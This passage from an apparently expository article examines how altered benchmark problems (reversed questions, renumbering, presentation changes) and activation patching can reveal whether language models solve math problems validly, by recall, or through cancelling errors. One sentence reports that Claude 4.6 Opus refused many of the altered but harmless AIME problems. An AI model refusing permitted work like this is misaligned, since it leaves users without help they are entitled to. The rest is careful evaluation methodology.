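In an example from the third row, the error cancels whatever numbers the problem uses. The park has 6 animals, but the model pairs the enclosures with the wrong animals and gets 15. The problem then defines a second quantity as 5 more than the number of animals and asks for 9 times the difference between the two. That difference is 5 whether the park has 6 animals or 15, so the answer is 45, or 22 modulo 23, either way. Asking for the second quantity would expose the mistake, since the correct value is 11 and the model's is 20.

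These proportions probably don't carry over to ordinary problems. About 15% of iGSM problems have the answer zero, so multiplying by zero can hide a mistake much more often. With only 23 possible values, two different quantities are also more likely to be equal. The checker misses some mistakes because it checks which quantities a step uses but not how the step combines them.

Puduppully and colleagues also kept the text of some problems but asked for a different quantity, to test whether the model calculates only what the question needs. On problems generated with 20 operations, the share of correct answers that came with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. Most of the extra steps belonged to the calculation for the original question.

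They did not use the new questions to look for hidden mistakes, but iGSM would make that possible. Researchers could take every problem that a model answered correctly despite a wrong step and write two new versions, one with different numbers and one that asks for the quantity in the wrong step. They could then count how often each change produces a wrong answer. Making the same changes to problems with valid solutions would show how many of those failures come from new mistakes rather than the original wrong step.

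### Reversed questions

*GSM-Plus* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) altered the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K in eight ways, including reversal. In one original problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, earning $18. The reversed version gives the $18 and asks for the price of an egg.

The models of the time did fairly well with new numbers but much worse on what Li and colleagues call arithmetic variation. That category includes questions with an extra operation as well as reversed questions, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of reversal.

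Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ReverseMath*, studied reversal separately. Their pipeline hides one number in a problem and adds the original answer as a known fact. Gemini 3 Flash rewrites the text to ask for the hidden number, then checks that the new question has a unique answer that matches it. The researchers tested 20 open models, sampling ten responses to each question. These are some of the average accuracies:

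| Model | GSM8K: original | GSM8K: reversed | AIME 2025: original | AIME 2025: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 96.6% | 96.5% | 41.8% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 96.4% | 95.6% | 4.6% | 36.8% |
| Nemotron-32B | 93.2% | 89.0% | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 86.5% | 81.8% | 1.1% | 23.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 57.4% | 42.9% | 0.4% | 7.5% |

On GSM8K, 15 of the 20 models did worse on the reversed questions, but on AIME 2025, 14 did better. Zhao and colleagues suggest that low starting scores and the small number of problems partly explain the gains. The numbers in a problem's text are also often small, which may make them easier to guess than an AIME answer between 0 and 999. In either case, we can learn little about hidden mistakes from a change in accuracy after reversal.

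In another of their results, which is closer to the question, models failed the reversed versions of many GSM8K problems that they had still solved after GSM-Symbolic changed the numbers. Mistakes that cancel whatever the numbers are would produce this pattern, but so would the difficulty of working backwards. Some failures would also appear on any second test of problems chosen because a model had solved them. The researchers did not check the original solutions for mistakes, so we can't tell these explanations apart.

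A wrong answer is more informative when it matches a prediction. A model that replies 75 when asked for Maya's last page has probably miscounted in the expected way, while a reply of 60 could come from several different errors.

A model that repeats the old answer may not be recalling it, because a reversed question contains that answer. The models repeated it in 1.4% of their replies to reversed GSM8K questions. The rate was 5.7% for a cruder version that added the new question after the original one, so some models may have answered the original question instead.

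### Writing the same number differently

Changing how a number looks without changing its value does not expose a cancelled mistake. *GSM-Identity* (Negi, Puccetti and Esuli, 2026) replaced one number in each GSM8K question with an equal expression, such as 7 + (42/42) or log(exponential(8)) for 8. With a plain prompt, accuracy on questions with logarithms and exponentials fell from 95.8% to 89.8% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 85.8% to 35.6% for Gemma-2-9B.

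Replacing a number with an equal expression tests whether a model can handle the expression. In the page problem, replacing 74 with 73 + (42/42) leaves the miscount at 59 and the rounded answer at 10. Some expressions also allow new mistakes that don't change the answer. One question replaces 3 with 3.0 × (0.5 × 2), and a solver who ignores the brackets still gets 3.

Negi and colleagues had annotators look for errors in 400 answers, all of them marked incorrect, so their analysis can't show how many answers marked correct also contained mistakes.

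### Reasoning in words and running code

A program makes intermediate quantities easy to inspect, because each one usually has a name and a value. It also does the arithmetic reliably, even when the calculation it was given is wrong.

Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, compared three ways of solving problems with Claude Haiku 4.5. The model reasoned in words, wrote a single Python program, or wrote and ran code one step at a time. Each method faced the same 1,000 pairs of GSM8K originals and GSM-Symbolic variants:

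| Method | Originals | Variants | Losses | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | 97.9% | 96.6% | 18 | 5 |
| Single program | 97.2% | 95.5% | 31 | 14 |
| Code in steps | 96.4% | 95.0% | 25 | 11 |

Code did not make the model more consistent, and the differences between the methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.096). That p-value is unreliable because the test treats the pairs as independent, but GSM-Symbolic has only 100 templates, so the same original problems appear repeatedly. One problem, about a man who writes letters to his pen pals, appears eight times, and the stepwise code gave 6 hours instead of 3 every time.

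Kutakh suggests that Haiku 4.5 already handles school arithmetic well, which leaves little for code to improve. The comparison was scored only on final answers, so a program with two mistakes that cancel would have counted as a success.

Code can also be rerun with new inputs. *ExeCRE* (2026) does this on GSM8K by changing the numbers in a generated program, and uses the results to decide whether to trust the program or the model's direct answer. This has the same weakness as renumbering. A program that divides 74 − 15 by 6 and rounds will agree with a correct one whenever the new last page gives a whole-number answer. Printing the page count before the division exposes the error on the first run, because it shows 59 instead of 60.

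## Working out from the results which method a model used

Each kind of variant so far is designed to detect one way of reaching a correct answer by accident. Testers usually don't know in advance which way to look for, so they need variants that distinguish between all of them. The average-speed problem is a simple example. A car drives for 2 hours at 40 km/h and 2 hours at 60 km/h, so its average speed is 50 km/h.

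Changing only the times, to 1 hour and 3 hours, doesn't distinguish a model that takes the plain mean of the speeds from one that recalls the answer, because both still give 50. The speeds have to change as well.

### Four sets of variants

Suppose the tester writes four sets of 20 variants, each variant with its own numbers. Here is one example from each set:

- **Set A** keeps the times equal: 3 hours at 50 km/h and 3 hours at 70 km/h.
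- **Set B** makes them unequal: 1 hour at 50 km/h and 3 hours at 70 km/h.
- **Set C** gives equal distances instead of times: 60 km at 30 km/h and 60 km at 60 km/h.
- **Set D** describes the same journeys as set B but asks for the total distance.

Each method predicts an answer to each example:

| Method | Original | Set A | Set B | Set C | Set D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total distance over total time (valid) | 50 | 60 | 65 | 40 | 260 |
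| Plain mean of the speeds | 50 | 60 | 60 | 45 | Uncertain |
| Recall of the old answer | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50, if it still recalls it |
| Each speed paired with the other's time | 50 | 60 | 55 | 50 | 220 |
| Distance and time both doubled | 50 | 60 | 65 | 40 | 520 |

The plain mean doesn't give a distance, so it makes no definite prediction for set D. A model might multiply the mean by the total time, which gives 60 × 4 = 240. Set D uses unequal times because the same shortcut would give the correct distance, 360 km, on set A's journey.

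The set C example cannot distinguish recall from the error of pairing each speed with the other's time, because both give 50. Doubling both speeds would separate them. The valid method would then give 80, the plain mean 90 and the wrong pairing 100, while recall would stay at 50. Comparing every formula on every variant before the test would catch such overlaps.

### Three constructed models

The tallies below are invented to show the reasoning. All three models solve the original problem.

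| Set | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: equal times | 2 correct, 17 "50", 1 other | 19 correct, 1 other | 18 correct, 2 other |
| B: unequal times | 1 correct, 16 "50", 3 other | 0 correct, 19 plain mean, 1 other | 17 correct, 1 plain mean, 2 other |
| C: equal distances | 0 correct, 14 "50", 6 other | 1 correct, 18 plain mean, 1 other | 16 correct, 4 other |
| D: total distance | 12 correct, 2 "50", 6 other | 18 correct, 2 mean × total time | 19 correct, 1 other |

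Model 1 relies on recall. Its pass rates on sets B and C are almost the same as model 2's, so those rates alone can't distinguish the two. Its wrong answers do distinguish them, because it answered "50" on 47 of the 60 variants in sets A to C, whatever the numbers were. But it found the total distance in 12 of 20 cases. So it can multiply speeds by times and add the results, but apparently doesn't when it recognizes the question.

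Model 2 takes the plain mean. A test that used only set A would have given it 95% and not revealed this error. On sets B and C, 37 of its 40 answers are exactly the plain mean, which arithmetic slips would be very unlikely to produce. Set D shows that it can usually find a distance, so the error is in how it averages.

Model 3 appears to use a valid method but make some slips. It has 18, 17 and 16 correct answers on the first three sets, and differences that small could easily be due to chance. One of its seven wrong answers on sets B and C equals the plain mean. If each slip had a one in ten chance of producing that value, at least one of seven would match it 52% of the time, so the match is very weak evidence that model 3 uses the plain mean. The results on set D also make it unlikely that model 3 doubles the distance and the time, because the distances it gave would then be twice the correct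 ones.

### A model that mixes methods

Suppose a fourth model gets 19 right on each of sets A and D. On set B it gives 11 correct answers, 8 plain means and 1 other wrong answer. On set C it gives 3 correct answers, 16 plain means and 1 other wrong answer.

The model seems to use both methods. A valid method with many slips could also explain a pass rate of 55% on set B, but slips wouldn't produce eight plain means. The choice of method may be more or less random, or it may depend on something in the question. Running each set B variant ten times would help to separate these explanations. If the choice is random, most variants should produce both answers. If it depends on the question, some variants should nearly always produce the plain mean and others almost never.

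The model gave more plain means on set C, possibly because set C doesn't state the times and the model uses the plain mean when it has to work them out. The tester could check this by adding the times to the set C questions and changing nothing else. If the plain means disappear, the model can weight the speeds but fails to calculate the weights.

This model uses both methods, and both give 50 on the original problem, so the tester can't tell which one it used there and can only estimate how often it uses each. It gave the plain mean in 8 of 20 answers, so its rate of doing so on questions like those in set B could be anywhere from 22% to 61%.

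### Which change exposes which route

The table covers the average-speed problem, but the same kinds of change can be made to other problems. "Misses" means that the model would still get the right answer.

| Route to the right answer | New numbers, special feature kept (A) | New numbers, special feature removed (B) | Original steps no longer fit (C) | New question (D) | New names, wording or layout |
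|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled answer | Exposes | Exposes | Exposes | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Recalled steps | Misses | Misses | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Rival method (plain mean) | Misses | Exposes | Exposes | Uncertain | Misses |
| Error that cancels for some numbers (wrong pairing) | Misses | Exposes | Exposes | Exposes | Misses |
| Error that cancels for all numbers (doubling) | Misses | Misses | Misses | Exposes | Misses |
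| Valid method with slips | Scattered errors | Scattered errors | Scattered errors | Scattered errors | Scattered errors |

The special feature here is that the two times are equal. Set C doesn't give the times, so a model that knows only the remembered steps "multiply each speed by its time, add, divide by the total time" will probably fail, though we can't predict its answer. If it can also work out the times, it will pass.

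The last column is uncertain for recall because a model can sometimes still recall an answer when the problem is reworded. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) uses "memorization" only for the retrieval of exact text, and calls recall that still works after rewording "comprehension". New wording might expose memorization in that narrow sense, but a tester who wants to know whether the model worked out the 50 should count both as recall.

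### Presentation changes as controls

A presentation control changes the names, wording or layout of a problem but leaves the mathematics alone. For example, the car becomes a van, or the two parts of the journey appear in a list. Every method in the table of predictions still gives 50, so a model that gives another answer is sensitive to presentation, and its failure doesn't point to any particular wrong method. Some of its failures on sets A to D may have the same cause, since those questions also have new text.

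*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* altered the same grade-school problems in two ways, by changing one number and by paraphrasing. After the number changed, the largest of the three models tested, with 32 billion parameters, still gave the old answer to 32% of the English problems without written reasoning and to 20% with it. It solved 81% of the paraphrased problems without written reasoning and 99% with it. The paper concludes that the models memorize to some extent but mostly recompute.

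These percentages are easy to misread because the model had ten attempts at each problem. If it had a 4% chance of giving the old answer on each attempt, it would give that answer at least once on 34% of problems. The old answer was also still correct for about a tenth of the edited questions. The loss after paraphrasing may have little to do with wording. A problem that the model solves one time in ten could qualify for the test, but even with the text unchanged, the model has only a 65% chance of solving it again in ten more attempts.

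The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* provides the clearest examples of failures to read. It alters the text of AIME problems by, for example, reversing the words, interleaving two problems or writing the text around the edge of a rectangle. If the altered text needs decoding, the prompt includes instructions.

In two of the altered versions, the text runs back and forth through a grid, along the rows in one and down and up the columns in the other. On the 2024 exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% with rows and 65% with columns, while Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking scored 16% with rows and about 1% with columns. The problems are identical, so Gemini's 34-point difference must come from reading the grid and is not evidence that its method for solving the problems is wrong.

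Some failures in this benchmark aren't wrong answers, including Claude 4.6 Opus's many refusals. On the rectangle layout, Nemotron-7B solved no problems and wrote an average of 27,000 tokens (word fragments), close to the limit of 32,000. Anyone diagnosing a model's method should count refusals and unfinished replies separately from wrong answers, because neither contains a wrong value to compare with the predictions.

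The researchers also gave models several unaltered problems in one prompt and scored only the last. Every open model they tested did worse on that problem than when it was the only one in the prompt. Putting twenty variants in a single prompt could therefore cause failures unrelated to the alterations, so each variant should go in a new conversation.

Milder changes have much less effect on the stronger models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* applied them to the 100 original problems behind GSM-Symbolic. The scores for altered text give more weight to larger changes:

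| Model | Original text | Reworded | With typing errors and other noise | Reformatted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0% | 96.5% | 98.9% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 91.7% | 93.5% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.3% | 86.7% | 85.3% | 81.2% |
| Phi4-mini | 72.3% | 68.5% | 47.2% | 73.2% |

A large drop in o4-mini's score on renumbered versions of these problems would be hard to attribute to the new text. Noise alone lowers Phi4-mini's score by 25 points, so a tester would need to check that the variants are free of typing errors before drawing conclusions from its failures.

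The way a problem is presented can also affect how a model reasons, not only how it reads the problem. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of sensitivity to prompts, used a judge model to rate the quality of other models' reasoning. Altered prompts lowered the ratings, and reasoning that led to correct answers tended to be rated higher. An unfamiliar layout might therefore make a model switch from a valid method to a worse one, although a judge may also rate reasoning higher because its answer is right.

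### Tracing failures inside three small models

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) looked for the source of such failures inside the models. They paired 677 GSM8K problems with versions that had new names or new number formats, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". They counted flips, pairs in which the model solved the original but failed the altered version.

A model of this kind processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every token. Activation patching copies hidden states from one run of the model into another to see whether the answer changes. Han and colleagues took 60 flips from each model and copied states from the successful run on the original into the failed run on the altered version, at the positions where the two texts differed.

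| Model | Flips after new names | Flips after new number formats | Failures corrected by patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 3 of 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 43 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 0 of 60 |

The flip rates are very high for such small changes. But they count answers that went from right to wrong and not those that went from wrong to right, so they include ordinary inconsistency. A tester who saw a flip rate of 63.1% should also check how the scoring program extracts answers, because a model given "5 dollars" in a problem may write its own answer in the same format, and the program could misread it.

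In the patching experiments, restoring the hidden states at particular layers often corrected Llama's failures, so Han and colleagues call them localized. They describe Qwen's and Mistral's failures as spread through the network. The best repair they tried corrected only 12.2% of Llama's failures, 7.2% of Qwen's and 5.2% of Mistral's.

A patching result is more trustworthy when researchers compare it with the effects of other patches. *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026) sets out three such comparisons. One copies states from the same run, which should change nothing. Another copies them from a different problem, and the third overwrites an unrelated stretch of text of the same length. The main patch should have a larger effect than all three. *Fragile Reasoning* reports its recovery rates without these comparisons, and another of its experiments suggests that they are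 needed. Switching off one component in a single layer, without restoring anything from the successful run, corrected up to 29 of Qwen's 60 failures. Any disturbance to the calculation may change some answers, and with 28 layers to try, a few will change to the right one.

Even a well-controlled patch wouldn't identify the method. If a model solved the original average-speed problem by taking the plain mean, restoring its hidden states would restore both the plain mean and the correct answer.

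Patching the hidden states for particular words could come closer to showing which method a model used. *Lost in Reordering* (2026) did this for questions in Hindi and Malayalam, with separate patches for numbers, units, operation words and other categories. In an average-speed problem, a tester could replace only the hidden states for the two times. A model that weights the speeds by time should then change its answer, while one that takes the plain mean should not. Recall also ignores the times, so the tester would still need another test for it.

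### Do internal measurements confirm the diagnosis?

So far, internal measurements mostly predict whether a model will fail, not which method it used. *LPDS* compares a solution's hidden states with those of other solutions that reached the correct answer on problems from the same template. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM-Symbolic problems, a randomly chosen wrong solution was farther from this reference group than a randomly chosen correct one 80% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

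Counting the edits needed to turn one written solution into another did almost as well, at 78%, so the hidden states added little beyond the text. Both measures have a further weakness for diagnosis, because the reference group contains every solution with a correct answer. On a template with equal times, every solution in that group could use a plain mean, and a valid solution would then look like an outlier.

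Other work looks for a general sign of recall inside the model. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) discusses a 2025 claim by Hong and colleagues that a single direction in a model's hidden states controls the balance between reasoning and memorization. The paper accepts that one direction can separate questions that call for reasoning from those that call for facts, but asks whether that direction stays the same after further training. Separating two kinds of question is also easier than telling whether a model reasoned or recalled on a single question that allows both.

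One way to test for recall without access to hidden states is to check whether the model can complete the problem's original text, as Fascendini and colleagues did with riddles. If model 1 could closely complete the average-speed problem, that would support the diagnosis of recall independently of its answers.

### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition, now under way, that tests whether internal evidence can predict results on altered problems. Its set of 180 problems comes from the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a contest for AI systems on olympiad-level problems, and from other competitions. Half of the problems were previously unpublished.

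Mathematicians are annotating each problem with a chain of reasoning written as a program, which the organizers can use to generate variants. The printed example is a geometry problem with placeholders for the three side lengths of a triangle. The program has seven steps. It finds one length after another, then uses the last two steps to write the length BE as a fraction m/n in lowest terms and return m + n.

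As printed, this program gives wrong answers for some triangles because it considers only fractions with denominators up to 999. For example, a triangle with BC = 101, CA = 120 and AB = 40 meets the stated conditions. Its BE is 6,212,409/448,709 and the correct answer is 6,661,118, but the program can't return anything above about 15,000 for it. A later check may remove such cases, but the printed conditions don't.

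The organizers also report some early drops in accuracy, each on a single problem:

| Model | Change | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Rewording | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Typing errors | 60% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | Renaming | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Changes designed by experts, same answer | 70% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5 | Made unanswerable | 100% | 10% |

These are selected examples, so they don't show how often leading models fail. Every rate is a multiple of 10%, which suggests ten attempts at each version. If so, a difference at least as large as Gemini's drop, in either direction, would occur by chance 37% of the time, and one as large as GPT-5.2's 9% of the time. The drop on the unanswerable version is far too large to be chance, but it may show a failure to notice that something is missing rather than a wrong method on the original. GPT-5.2's drop was on the triangle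 problem, but the fault in the program shouldn't have affected it, because rewording doesn't change the numbers.

Competitors in the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* receive a problem, a model that solves it and a type of change to the problem. Their system must predict whether the model will still succeed after the change, and it may use the model's hidden states, its weights or the probabilities it gives to each token. The organizers have tried two simple systems on one 8-billion-parameter model, in a test where guessing would be right half the time. One uses the hidden state at the end of the question and was right 58% of the time (±7.5 points). The other uses signs of the model's confidence while it reasons and was right 69% of the time (±10 points). The results workshop is scheduled for 11 December 2026, according to the challenge's site.

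A high score in this competition would show that internal evidence can predict how a model answers altered problems. It wouldn't independently confirm which method the model used, because the organizers decide which models are "robust" from those same answers. If the changes never broke the condition that a wrong method depends on, a model using that method would count as robust. For example, Model 2 would be labeled robust if it were tested only on set A, and a system that correctly detected that it uses the plain mean would lose a point.
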